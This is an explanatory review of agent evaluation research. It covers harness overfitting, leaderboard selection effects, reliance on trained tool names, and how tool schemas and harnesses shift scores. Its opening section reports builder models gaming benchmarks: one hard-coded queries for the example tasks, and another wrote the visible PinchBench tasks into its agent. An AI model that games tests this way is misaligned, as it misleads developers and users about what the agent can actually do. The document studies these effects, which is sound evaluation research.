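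However, overfitting can cause a crash. The builder Qwen3.6 wrote a database agent that looked for phrases from the two examples and ran queries written for them in advance. The agent scored 96 on the examples, but on five of the six unseen cases it stopped almost immediately with the message "Unknown case type: None", and on the sixth it looked for a table that did not exist.

The "Optimization" tasks allow a cleaner comparison. The builder receives a working agent and improves it on 10 to 50 tasks from an existing benchmark, in up to five rounds. The researchers then test the highest-scoring version on other tasks from the same benchmark. Over 25 attempts, the chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible tasks but only 1.8 points on the unseen ones.

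Selection alone could produce a gap of this size. If five versions each had a true success rate of 50% and were scored independently on 20 tasks, the highest score would on average be 13 points too high. In 19 of the 25 attempts, the chosen version tied with the runner-up or beat it by one visible task. But in 14 attempts, the researchers found that the builder had also written the visible tasks into its agent. On PinchBench, a benchmark of office work, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made its agent sort tasks by keyword and follow instructions written for the visible categories. The agent gained 59.4 points on the visible tasks and lost 15.1 on the unseen ones.

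*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language models that improve an agent's harness. In 115 of 162 attempts, the final version's test score was lower than the best score during tuning. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was overfitting or a difference between the tuning tasks and the test tasks.

Tuning can also bring real improvements. In one AgentSWE attempt on BrowseComp, DeepSeek-V4-Flash broadened the way its agent read replies and revised its research instructions, and success on unseen questions rose from 18% to 46%. *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination* (2026) describes harnesses tuned on questions from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest. These harnesses raised average accuracy on the 2023 and 2024 contests from 18.5% to over 27%, even with a larger model than the one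 used for tuning. A high score after tuning therefore doesn't prove overfitting, which has to be judged by the gain on unseen tasks.

### Private versions on a public leaderboard

Outsiders cannot correct for selection if they don't know how many versions a developer tried. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this problem on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two answers from anonymous chatbots. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots rather than agents, but selection works the same way. Companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model and publish the score of only one. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to the Llama 4 release.

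The paper gives two inconsistent results from its simulation of how much a company could gain from this. One passage reports about 100 points from ten versions, and another reports about 50 points from 20 versions. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes against the other model, and one with a 50-point lead wins about 57%.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed these figures in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, objecting that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to raise a model's share of the votes in an even contest from 50% to 51.6%. The spread does determine the size of the simulated gain, so the simulation shows that an advantage exists but not how large it was.

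Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a model on the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap and that the difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, but a company that publishes only the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

The operators' best argument is that people keep voting after a model's release. These new votes played no part in choosing the version, so the advantage fades as they accumulate. LMArena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. A static benchmark gets no new evidence like this, and running the winning version again on the same 500 tasks cannot remove the advantage it got from happening to suit them.

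The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI company Cohere and have entered models themselves, say only a few favoured companies knew about private testing. LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could take part.

### Why ImageNet and Kaggle held up

Researchers have reused test sets for decades, and this has inflated scores less than theory might suggest. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test, models scored lower on the new version, but their ranking hardly changed. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 additional points on the new one, so the more accurate models lost slightly less. Adaptive overfitting should have hurt the newer models most, because they followed more years of tuning on the same images. The researchers could also recover the original accuracies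 almost exactly by using only the easiest new images, which suggests that the drop came from harder images.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of harder new data by studying 120 competitions on Kaggle, which randomly divides each test set into a public and a private part. Participants submit answers for the whole set but see only their score on the public part. The private part decides the final ranking. A submission that had overfitted through repeated feedback should therefore do better on the public part than on the private part.

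The two scores usually agreed closely, even in a competition with 35,000 submissions. The researchers saw some signs of overfitting among the best submissions, but the effect was typically below one percentage point. The competitions with large gaps had other problems, such as a split that was not properly random or a test set with only about 100 examples in one part. The researchers suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

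Agent benchmarks are far smaller than the ImageNet test set that researchers reused. The original τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and WebArena has 812, while the ImageNet set has 50,000 images. If someone tried 1,000 image classifiers on that set, each with a true accuracy of 80%, luck would be expected to raise the best score by only about 0.6 points.

Kaggle also hides the correct answers from participants, whereas many agent benchmarks don't hide theirs. The solutions to SWE-bench tasks, for example, are on the public web. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though, because the labels of the reused ImageNet images were public too. ImageNet's size probably helped as well. A developer can write rules by hand for a few hundred web tasks, as STeP's developers did, but hardly for 50,000 photographs.

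Kaggle limits how often participants can submit. Nobody can enforce such a limit on a benchmark that developers run themselves, though the cost may discourage frequent runs. Kapoor and colleagues calculated in 2024 that one run through the full SWE-bench could cost over $8,000. Roelofs and colleagues doubt that limits on reuse make much difference, but their evidence comes mostly from large test sets. If a developer tests ten independent, equally good versions of an agent, each with a 50% success rate, and reports the best score, the benchmark would need about 5,900 tasks to keep the expected inflation from luck below one percentage point.

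## Do agents learn what tools do, or only the names they were trained with?

An agent can learn to rely on the names of its tools instead of what the tools do, and some kinds of training encourage this. The best-studied example is trajectory fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy the recorded runs of a stronger teacher model.

The AgentLM models are versions of Meta's Llama 2 that researchers trained on runs from AgentBench, a collection of test environments. One of these is WebShop, a simulated online shop with only two actions, `search` and `click`. AgentLM may pass a WebShop test because it has learned that `click` selects a product, or because "click" usually came next in its training runs. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) point out in *One Task, Many Interfaces* that both habits earn the same reward, so training does not favour reading the tool descriptions.

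### Renaming the actions in 16 environments

Gu and colleagues developed PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation) to tell these two explanations apart. They applied it to six environments from AgentBench and ten from a similar collection, AgentGym. Software between the agent and the environment replaces the action names in everything the agent reads, then translates the agent's calls back to the original names. The tasks, scoring and action descriptions stay the same. If the agent uses an old name, it gets an error message.

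Each agent takes the test with the original names, with synonyms and with meaningless symbols. In AgentGym's version of the household benchmark ALFWorld, `go to` becomes `navigate to` or `z1`, and `heat` becomes `warm` or `z7`. Several reviewers checked that each synonym kept the original meaning and made the action no easier or harder to understand.

The researchers tested the existing AgentLM models on AgentBench. For AgentGym, they fine-tuned four newer models themselves and tested each one before and after. The results differ widely:

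| Agent | Environment | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-14b | WebShop (AgentBench) | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WebShop (AgentBench) | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-14B before fine-tuning | WebShop (AgentGym) | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-14B after fine-tuning | WebShop (AgentGym) | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-14B before fine-tuning | ALFWorld (AgentGym) | 50.5 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
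| Qwen3-14B after fine-tuning | ALFWorld (AgentGym) | 55.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |

AgentLM-14b lost nearly its whole score when two tool names changed. Tajdini and colleagues found the same with the smaller AgentLM-7B, whose WebShop score fell from 78.9 to 5.5 when they renamed `search` and `click` to `find` and `press`. But Qwen3-14B gained 79 points on WebShop from fine-tuning and kept more than 70 of them under each of two sets of new names, so most of what it learned there was about shopping and did not depend on the tool names.

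On ALFWorld, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's score by 4.5 points with the original names, but the model scored 5 points lower than before training with synonyms and 9 points lower with symbols. There were 200 tasks, so chance could explain a single difference of this size. But with symbols, all four fine-tuned models scored lower than before training, by 0.5 to 14.5 points. Fine-tuning may also have damaged other skills. Qwen3-14B's scores on a maze game and on Wordle fell from 100 to 32 with the original names, so familiar names may have hidden some general damage on ALFWorld too.

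Gu and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to learn what tools do if it has few tools and many recorded runs to learn from, and that memorising names is easier with many tools and limited data. Qwen3-14B's results are consistent with this. Its score in SciWorld, a text simulation of science experiments with 26 actions, fell from 81.2 to 65.5 with synonyms and to 54.5 with symbols, a far bigger drop than in the two-action shop. But AgentLM's performance collapsed in a shop that also had only two actions, which doesn't fit the explanation. AgentLM and Qwen3-14B differ in base model, training runs and test set-up, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

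### "Use press instead"

In two failed runs, agents kept using the action names they were trained with after being told the new ones. One was a fine-tuned agent shopping for a men's dress shirt on WebShop. Its instructions listed two valid actions, `find` and `press`, but it tried to select an option with `click[delft]`. The environment replied that `click` was invalid and that it should use `press`. The agent's next action was `click[xx-large]`, which brought the same reply. In ALFWorld, an agent wrote `go to desk 1`, was told that the action was now `navigate to`, and then wrote `go to drawer 1`.

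Each failed call uses up one of a limited number of steps. When synonyms replaced the tool names in SciWorld, the small model Gemma3-4B used an old name an average of 0.15 times per task before fine-tuning and 13.2 times after it. For Qwen3-14B, the average rose from 0.03 to 3.9.

Such habits can also come from a model's general training. In a database environment, Gemma3-4B used the old label, `sql`, almost seven times per task before any fine-tuning on recorded runs. That word conventionally marks a block of database code, so it appears many times in the programming text used to train models.

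### Measuring a preference for old names

Gu and colleagues also measured which name an agent prefers when both work. They listed each action under its original name and a synonym, told the agent that the two were equivalent, and counted how often it used each. They ran every task twice, with the order of the two lists reversed, in case agents simply preferred whichever came first. From the counts they calculated a score called Interface Reliance:

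IR = exp( (1/K) × Σ log[ (n_ori + α) / (n_syn + α) ] )

Here K is the number of tasks, and n_ori and n_syn are the numbers of calls in one task that use the original name and the synonym, respectively. The constant α, normally 1, prevents division by zero. An IR of 1 means the agent has no overall preference, and an IR of 3 means it uses the original name about three times as often as the synonym in a typical task.

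Suppose that in one task an agent uses the synonym once and never the original name, and in another it uses the original name 20 times and never the synonym. The ratios are (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and (20 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 21. The formula takes their geometric mean, √(0.5 × 21), so IR is about 3.2. An ordinary average would give 10.75, almost entirely because of the longer task. The researchers saw many tasks of both types when they tested GPT-3.5 in a grid world called BabyAI.

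In SciWorld, all four models had an IR below 1 before fine-tuning and between 2.7 and 7.7 after it. In Wordle, the IR stayed close to 1. An agent with an IR near 1 can still fail without the old names. AgentLM-70b's IR on WebShop was 0.93, but its score fell from 50.2 to 2.3 when synonyms replaced the old names, and to zero when symbols did. Choosing between the old and new names is evidently an easier test than working with only the new ones.

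The preference can rise and fall during training. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over the recorded AgentBench runs and tested it after each pass. In the database environment, early training raised the score with the original names, lowered the scores with new names, and raised IR. Later, the scores with new names recovered and IR fell slightly. The recovery was weaker in an environment where agents operate a Linux computer. In SciWorld, the gap between scores with original and new names lasted through all eight passes for both Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B. A developer who picks the version that scores best with the original names could therefore pick one that depends heavily on them.

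### Small test sets and imperfect controls

Some of these results rest on very few tasks. AgentGym's weather and film environments have 20 tasks each, so one task changes the score by five percentage points, and the maze game and Wordle have 25 each. The paper lists 50 tasks for AgentBench's ALFWorld, but the scores it reports there, such as 45%, can't come from 50 tasks and could come from 20. The largest drops also come from AgentLM, whose base model dates from 2023.

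Models without the fine-tuning sometimes do worse with new names too. On AgentBench's WebShop, GPT-5-mini scored 36.2 with the original names, 34.2 with synonyms and 1.3 with symbols. On AgentGym's version, its score fell from 21.9 to about 7 with either set of new names. The new names may have made shopping harder for every agent, or GPT-5-mini may have habits from training that OpenAI has not described. In either case, it is a poor control for the symbols test on WebShop, although GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 did much better.

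In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, Gu and colleagues wrote that trajectory fine-tuning "substantially amplifies" shortcuts. In the ICML version, they wrote that it "can amplify" reliance on familiar interfaces, with sharp drops in several environments. The later wording fits the results better.

### The names that small models expect

Small language models can get tool names wrong even without this kind of fine-tuning. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* that these models often call plausible tools that do not exist, apparently because the schema uses different names from the ones the models tend to generate. The researchers renamed the tools instead of retraining the models.

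The method gives the model a tool's description and asks it 32 times to invent a name for the tool. It then picks the suggestion that has the most near-matches in spelling among the others. This assumes that a model repeatedly suggests names it saw often in training. Software then translates between the chosen names and the real ones.

The new names raised accuracy in most of the tests. The largest gain, 17 points, came from Llama3.2-3B on tasks where it had to recognise that no suitable tool existed. Llama3.1-8B made 80% fewer calls to non-existent tools. On a separate benchmark, the new names raised Llama3.1-8B's accuracy at choosing a tool from 58.1% to 68.6%, while fine-tuning it on about 2,500 examples of tool use raised it only to 61.0%. Success on whole tasks improved less. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, Llama3.1-8B's success rate rose from 9.7% to 11.1%. Gains were also generally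 smaller for larger models.

Familiarity is only part of the explanation, because many of the new names were better. For example, a tool that turns text into decorative lettering was renamed from `Figlet` to `ascii_converter`. Three people with software development experience compared the old and new names without knowing which were new. They preferred the new name in about half of their judgements and the old one in about a tenth. Names chosen by human annotators also helped Llama3.1-8B nearly as much as its own suggestions did.

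Small models can often manage without meaningful names if the descriptions are good. When Tajdini and colleagues replaced all names with labels such as `function_01`, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on single tool calls fell only from 63.7% to 61.5%. *Live API-Bench* (2025) describes a similar experiment on questions about databases. Agents' accuracy fell by about 3% where each of 1,200 tools had an informative description, but to nearly zero where the tools were generic and the descriptions hard to interpret.

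Names cause more trouble when they point to the wrong tool. Tajdini and colleagues added a cheaper equivalent of the correct tool under a new name and changed the request to ask for a cost-effective option. Qwen2.5-3B then made the correct call 24.2% of the time with the original names and 41.9% of the time with neutral labels. The model used the cost information better when there was no misleading name to distract it.

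### Adding altered runs to the training data

If a model learns habits because its training runs all look alike, developers can make some of them look different. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in a problem setting they call OpenAgent, which covers changes in requests, tools, feedback and subject matter. They built a sandbox of questions about places and calculations, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs. In their method, perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, 30% of the training data consists of altered runs of three types:

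- The environment gives unexpected feedback, and the agent corrects its next call.
- A necessary tool fails with no replacement, and the agent declines to answer.
- The tools have new names and reworded documentation.

They then tested the model on four hard changes. In the first, a tool keeps its familiar name but its description forbids using it. In the others, an error message points to a replacement tool, the tools must run in the reverse of the usual order, or a fatal error makes the task impossible. The first three columns of figures show how many points accuracy changed from the unaltered tasks, and the last shows how often the model correctly refused.

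| Training data | Forbidden tool | Replacement tool | Reversed order | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2% |
| Ordinary runs only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| With altered feedback | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| With impossible tasks | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| With new names and wording | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| With all three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

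Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more fragile to all four changes than it had been before. Training on the altered runs removed most of the damage, but each type of alteration helped mainly with the problem it resembled. For example, practice with correctable errors did almost nothing for refusals. Part of the success also comes from a close match between training and test. The researchers' example of altered feedback in training is a redirection to another tool, and the test for it is also a redirection.

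None of the altered runs reversed the order of the tools, but new names and wording alone still reduced the loss with the reversed order from 28.0 to 10.6 points. A model that has to read the documentation to identify a tool may also notice there that the tool now needs another tool's output first.

### Reinforcement learning on altered tools

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks itself and receives a reward for good results, instead of copying a teacher. Lv and colleagues found that a model trained this way kept more of its accuracy than the fine-tuned model when tool names were misleading or random. They think this is because a model earns less reward if it ignores tool descriptions. However, both models did badly when the order of the tools was reversed.

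Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *AgentRobustBench*, which applies 22 kinds of change, in four groups, to 199 single-step tasks. Across 21 models, typos and paraphrases lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Extra, confusing tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points, and errors while a tool was running lowered it by about 30. The largest loss, about 40 points, came from misleading names and from notes about cost or speed. Models often chose a tool whose name suggested it was cheap or fast, even though its description listed a higher cost.

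The researchers compared two versions of Qwen2.5-3B, one fine-tuned on examples and the other trained by reinforcement learning. Runtime errors lowered accuracy by 57.7 points in the fine-tuned version and 31.5 points in the reinforcement-learning version. But misleading names and notes lowered the accuracy of both by about 45 points. Reinforcement learning doesn't teach a model to read tool descriptions if the names in its training tasks are always reliable.

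Zhou and colleagues therefore varied the practice tasks. Their method borrows from robotics, where engineers train robots in simulations with randomly varied lighting, friction and so on, in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation. They kept an existing reinforcement learning recipe, ToolRL, but replaced its 4,000 ordinary examples with altered ones. These covered typos, paraphrases, confusing extra tools, and misleading names and notes. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were:

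| | Trained on ordinary examples | Trained on altered examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered tasks | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Average accuracy on altered tasks | 40.4% | 46.3% |
| Loss from misleading names and notes | 45.0 points | 33.1 points |
| Loss from runtime errors | 31.5 points | 23.1 points |
| Loss from confusing extra tools | 14.3 points | 14.7 points |

The training didn't help the model handle confusing extra tools at all, even though it had practised with them. Most of these tools had the same name as the correct one, and the researchers suspect that a model of this size can't tell them apart.

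### Changes that training did not cover

Developers can't foresee every change to a tool, so training is most useful if it also helps with changes the model hasn't seen. The runtime errors in AgentRobustBench are one test of this, because the researchers left them out of training. Training still reduced the performance loss they caused by about 27%. Much of the improvement came from the model giving up less often when a call failed, but persistence isn't always the right response. For example, the benchmark gives full credit for a correct call after an "access denied" message, but in real use that call would probably fail again.

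In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a model only on typos, paraphrases and extra tools, then tested it on tasks with misleading names and notes. Its accuracy was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% after ordinary training. When they included misleading names and notes in a training set of the same size, accuracy reached 30.3%. Training on the other changes alone therefore gave just over a third of this improvement over ordinary training.

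Tajdini and colleagues explain why varied training may fall short. Each version of the interface earns its reward separately, so a model can learn a habit that suits all the versions it practises on and fails on the next. Their method, Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR), compares the model's choices across versions. One version of the tool list uses neutral names such as `function_01`. The other adds an inferior twin of each tool, for instance one marked as slower, then renumbers and shuffles everything. The software that makes the second list knows which of its tools match those in the first. During training, the model pays a penalty if its probabilities of choosing matching tools differ:

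D = Σ p(a) × log[ p(a) / q(a) ]

Here q(a) is the probability of choosing tool a from the neutral list, and p(a) is the probability of choosing its match from the altered list. If the model gives two tools probabilities of 90% and 10% on the neutral list but 50% each on the altered one, the penalty is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51, using natural logarithms. If the probabilities are the same on both lists, the penalty is zero.

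The finished agent always works with neutral names, which software translates for it. The researchers tested it on changes they had not used in training, including the cheaper equivalent under a new name. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B when the request asked for the better option:

| Version | Unchanged tools | Cheaper or faster tool added |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, original names | 73.3% | 29.3% |
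| Same model, neutral names | 70.7% | 46.0% |
| Trained on altered tool lists, neutral names | 74.0% | 51.5% |
| CIPR, neutral names | 74.9% | 53.6% |

About two thirds of the total gain of 24 points came from hiding the names, which required no new training. The altered lists added 5.5 points and the penalty added 2.1. The test also partly resembled the training, in which the model had learned to avoid twins marked as worse. Without the twins, accuracy was 48.1%.

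The model still relied on names after CIPR training. With the tools in their original order, its accuracy on tasks with a cheaper or faster tool dropped from 60.5% to 28.7% when the researchers restored the original names. Retraining AgentLM-7B with a variant of the method raised its WebShop score under `find` and `press` from 5.5 to 76.0. But when the researchers swapped the two original names, so that each suggested the other action, the model scored zero both before and after retraining. On τ²-bench, which tests longer conversations with customers, the CIPR version of another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, had the smallest drop in score when tools changed. The version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the original names still scored higher, both with and without the changes.

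Giving agents more information about their tools during training may help them adapt to a changed interface, even if the training interface never varies. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained agents on ALFWorld with harnesses that differed in how much they explained. The sparsest gave one line about each tool. The richest described when each tool could be used and listed the valid tools after every step. Agents trained with the sparse harness did well on the original interface, sometimes about as well as the others, but their performance dropped drastically when the researchers both renamed and merged the tools. Agents trained with more information adapted better. Adding the information only after training worked less well. ALFWorld's simulator can calculate which tools are valid at each step, but a company's software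 may not be able to.

### Repairing calls without retraining

A company that uses someone else's model often can't retrain it when a tool changes. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) propose using a program to check each call against the current schema before the call runs. If the tool's name isn't in the schema, the model has to choose again from the available tools. If a required argument is missing or has the wrong form, the model gets a list of the errors and one chance to correct the call. Where the provider's software allows it, the choice of tool is already fixed for this correction, so an agent that ignores the advice to use `press` couldn't write `click`.

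The researchers tested the method on two sets of single tool calls after changing the interfaces by adding outdated examples to descriptions, renaming arguments and adding similar tools. With the changed tools, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 71.7% to 81.3% on 300 examples from conversations between several people, and from 58.0% to 80.5% on 200 examples from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. A second attempt without the list of errors raised accuracy by only one or two points. Some of the improvement did not come from repairing damage caused by the changes, since the model had also got 10 of the 29 corrected calls in the first set and 12 of the 45 in the second wrong with the original tools.

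On the conversation examples, changing the arguments, mainly by renaming them, lowered this model's accuracy by 0.7 points. Outdated descriptions lowered it by 1.3 points, and a single extra tool with a similar description lowered it by 4.7. This suggests that a company should worry more about adding similar tools than about renaming an argument. The researchers did not rename the tools themselves, so these results do not contradict the collapses on WebShop.

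The results for other models varied. GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.5 points to the changes, so there was little to repair. Llama-4-Scout often failed to name any tool, even on the second attempt, and the method recovered only one of the 11 calls that the changes had broken. The check also can't catch a call that is valid but wrong, such as a call to a similar tool with all the arguments filled in correctly.

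## How much does a score depend on how tools are arranged and which harness is used?

An agent can pass most tasks with one arrangement of tools and fail all of them with another, even when both allow the same actions. Swapping one widely used harness for another usually changes the score much less.

To measure schema bias, Liu and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of device and service, such as thermostats, car navigation and calendars, with 168 actions in total. They wrote 2,748 requests, each needing one to six actions. An agent passes only if it carries out exactly the right actions with the right arguments. They then rewrote the tool schemas in nine ways without changing the requests or the actions.

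### One order change, written three ways

An invented shop can illustrate the formats. A customer wants order 1042 in size M. With an ordinary tool, which the researchers call the native schema, the agent makes one call:

```
modify_order(order_id="1042", size="M")
```

If the developer merges all the shop's tools into one, the agent has to give the name of the action as an argument:

```
execute(operation="modify_order",
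        modify_order::order_id="1042",
        modify_order::size="M")
```

In a transaction, the agent opens a request, fills in each argument separately and then confirms. The order changes only after the last call:

```
begin_modify_order()        (returns the code "t7")
set_modify_order_order_id(txn_id="t7", order_id="1042")
set_modify_order_size(txn_id="t7", size="M")
commit_modify_order(txn_id="t7")
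```

Liu and colleagues checked that their schemas were equivalent by translating each task's correct solution into each new schema and running it. Each run had to produce the same actions and final state as the native version. They ran about 50,000 of these checks before testing any models and found three programming errors.

The small model Qwen3-4B shows how unequal the effects are:

| Rewrite | What the agent has to deal with | Success |
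|---|---|---|
| None (native schema) | One tool for each action | 77% |
| Merge | One tool for everything in a domain | 36% |
| Split | A separate tool for each option, such as "heat" and "cool" | 76% |
| Nest | Arguments inside an extra layer | 77% |
| Rename | The domain's name in front of each tool name | 70% |
| Strip descriptions | Names only | 78% |
| Reorder | Arguments in a different order | 78% |
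| Transaction | Several calls for each action | 28% |
| Reference resolution | A first call that exchanges a value for a code | 77% |
| Schema discovery | A first call that looks up the actions and their arguments | 7% |

Renaming looks worse in this table than it is, because the renamed version also listed all 168 tools at once instead of only the 13 to 18 in one domain. Listing all 168 under their original names gave almost the same score, 71%.

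### No arrangement suits every model

Most of the rewrites have several versions, for a total of 32 schemas. Liu and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on all 32 and two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, on 13 of them. Both closed models' scores varied by 32 points across equivalent schemas. The closed models struggled most with long lists of tools, while most of the older open models failed worst on transactions and schema discovery.

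Merging all the tools in a domain lowered success by a median of 19 points, but the effect depended heavily on how they were merged. The researchers tried three formats for the merged tool's arguments. In the first, each action has its own labelled arguments, as in the shop example. In the second, all actions share one set of arguments, as in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In the third, each action has its own group of arguments, and the agent picks an action by filling in that action's group.

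| Model | Native | Labelled arguments | Shared arguments | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | 36% | 32% | 3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79% | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | 83% | 20% | 82% |

Qwen3-4B scores well above Gemma-4-12B with labelled arguments, but the ranking reverses with separate groups. The two models score about the same with the native schema.

The researchers also rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks: τ²-bench, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, AutomationBench and MCP-Atlas. Merging lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score from 73% to 6% on the Berkeley tasks and from 53% to 9% on AutomationBench. Nesting or reordering arguments never lowered its score by more than 9 points. On τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks, the effects were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

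These drops are surprisingly large, because Qwen3.5-27B had lost only one point from merging in the simulated domains. One likely reason is that agents in the simulated domains saw an error message after an invalid call and could try again, whereas the software on the existing benchmarks discarded invalid calls without a message.

### How the agents failed

The type of failure depended mainly on the schema. With merged tools, agents typically kept calling actions directly, as if `modify_order` were still a tool. The software rejected these calls, and the agents got stuck. With transactions, they wrote to a request they had never opened, or forgot to confirm a request. With schema discovery, they usually carried out the right actions with the wrong arguments, which produced no error. Other agents looped until they ran out of turns, picked the wrong merged tool, or carried out too few or too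 many actions.

Liu and colleagues reran the tests with software that carried out calls that broke the schema, as long as the intended action was clear. This raised Qwen3-4B's success with merged tools by 38 points, almost back to its native score. Qwen3-30B-A3B gained 69 points. Both models had mostly chosen the right action and failed because they wrote the call in the wrong form.

### Why renaming did little harm here

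Renaming two actions made AgentLM's performance in WebShop collapse, but in these tests even meaningless names such as `fn_1748c5` lowered the scores of eight of the nine open models by at most 3 points. The ninth, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 54% to 27%.

The difference comes largely from training. AgentLM had been trained in WebShop, but the nine models had not been trained in the simulated domains, so they had to read the schema. The schema also gave the same information in both names and descriptions, and Qwen3-4B did well with either meaningful names or descriptions alone.

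Merging tools disturbs a much more general habit than renaming them does. Most of the tool use that a model sees in training probably has one tool for each action, and renaming the tools doesn't change that pattern.

### Training on one schema or several

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 requests from eight of the domains. They trained some versions with only the native schema and rotated others through seven schemas, including merged tools, transactions and schema discovery. They tried both fine-tuning on correct runs and reinforcement learning.

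| Schema | Before training | Fine-tuning, native | Fine-tuning, seven schemas | Reinforcement learning, native | Reinforcement learning, seven schemas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 77% | 79% | 69% | 82% | 81% |
| Merged | 36% | 47% | 70% | 47% | 79% |
| Transaction | 28% | 18% | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Schema discovery | 7% | 2% | 74% | 13% | 75% |

Training on the native schema recovered little of the success lost on the hard schemas. Fine-tuning on it raised the native score by only 2 points and lowered success from 66% to 40% on a schema with one merged tool for each of the 12 domains, which shows overfitting to the interface. Training on seven schemas in rotation recovered much of the lost success, and reinforcement learning did so without lowering the native score.

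The improvement did not extend far beyond the schemas in the training data. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, success rose by 14.6 points on rewrites used in training and by 8.8 points on new combinations of them, but fell by 2.4 points on new kinds of rewrite. On the existing benchmarks, reinforcement learning with seven schemas raised scores by an average of 3 points on the rewrites used in training and 0.3 points on the others.

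Fine-tuning on transactions alone raised success with merged tools from 37% to 75%, and with schema discovery from 7% to 35%. This doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that training restores performance on a schema only if the schema is in the training data. Training on one unusual schema can evidently teach a model to pay more attention to others, though not reliably.

### Bad habits or harder tools?

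A low score with a rewritten schema doesn't prove overfitting, because some schemas are harder to use in themselves. An average request in the simulated domains needs 2.8 actions, and an average action has 2.4 arguments. In a transaction, each action takes one call to open it, one for each argument and one to confirm, which comes to about 12 calls per request. If an agent gets each call right 98% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, its chance of success is

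- with the native schema, 0.98^2.8 = 94%
- with transactions, 0.98^12.3 = 78%

The extra calls would lower this agent's score by 16 or 17 points even if it had no bad habits. Qwen3-4B's score fell by 49 points. It also followed the transaction format in 97% of short, single-action exercises, so it could use the format but didn't keep using it in longer tasks.

*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) names two parts of such a loss. The ceiling is the best result any model could get with a given harness, and the mismatch is how far the current model falls short of it. Training with a fixed harness changes only the mismatch, while a new harness can change both. In one experiment on simple web tasks, a new harness let the agent batch its clicks. The ceiling rose slightly, but the mismatch rose about ten times as much, so the agent did worse. After training with the new harness, it did better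 than an agent that had kept training with the old one.

By this measure, most of Qwen3-4B's trouble with schema discovery was mismatch, since training raised its success from 7% to 75%. Part of the mismatch was that the model didn't know the convention. One added sentence telling it to look up the arguments before calling a tool raised success by 45 points without any training. A similar sentence about transactions added only 6 points. Transactions themselves don't keep scores low, since the newer Qwen3.5 models scored at least 75% with them. Using them is mainly a hard skill for a small model, whereas its failures with merged tools come mostly from habit.

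### Three unknowns in one score

Tool schemas are only one part of a harness, and companies often test their own model in their own harness. Zhu and colleagues argue that nobody can then tell how much of a difference in scores comes from the models. A simple formula makes the problem clear:

score = a(model) + b(harness) + c(model, harness)

Here a is the model's general contribution, b is the harness's, and c is how well the two suit each other. If company 1 and company 2 each publish one score, the difference between them is

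(a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ − b₂) + (c₁₁ − c₂₂)

We can't work out three unknown differences from a single number, so Zhu and colleagues propose testing all models in the same harness. This removes b, but c remains because a shared harness may suit one model better than another.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, put the proposal into practice. They moved seven benchmarks into one shared harness, kept the tasks and the rules for success, and compared the results with scores from the benchmarks' original harnesses:

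| Model | Test | Original harness | Shared harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AgentBench, databases | 36.7% | 63.3% |
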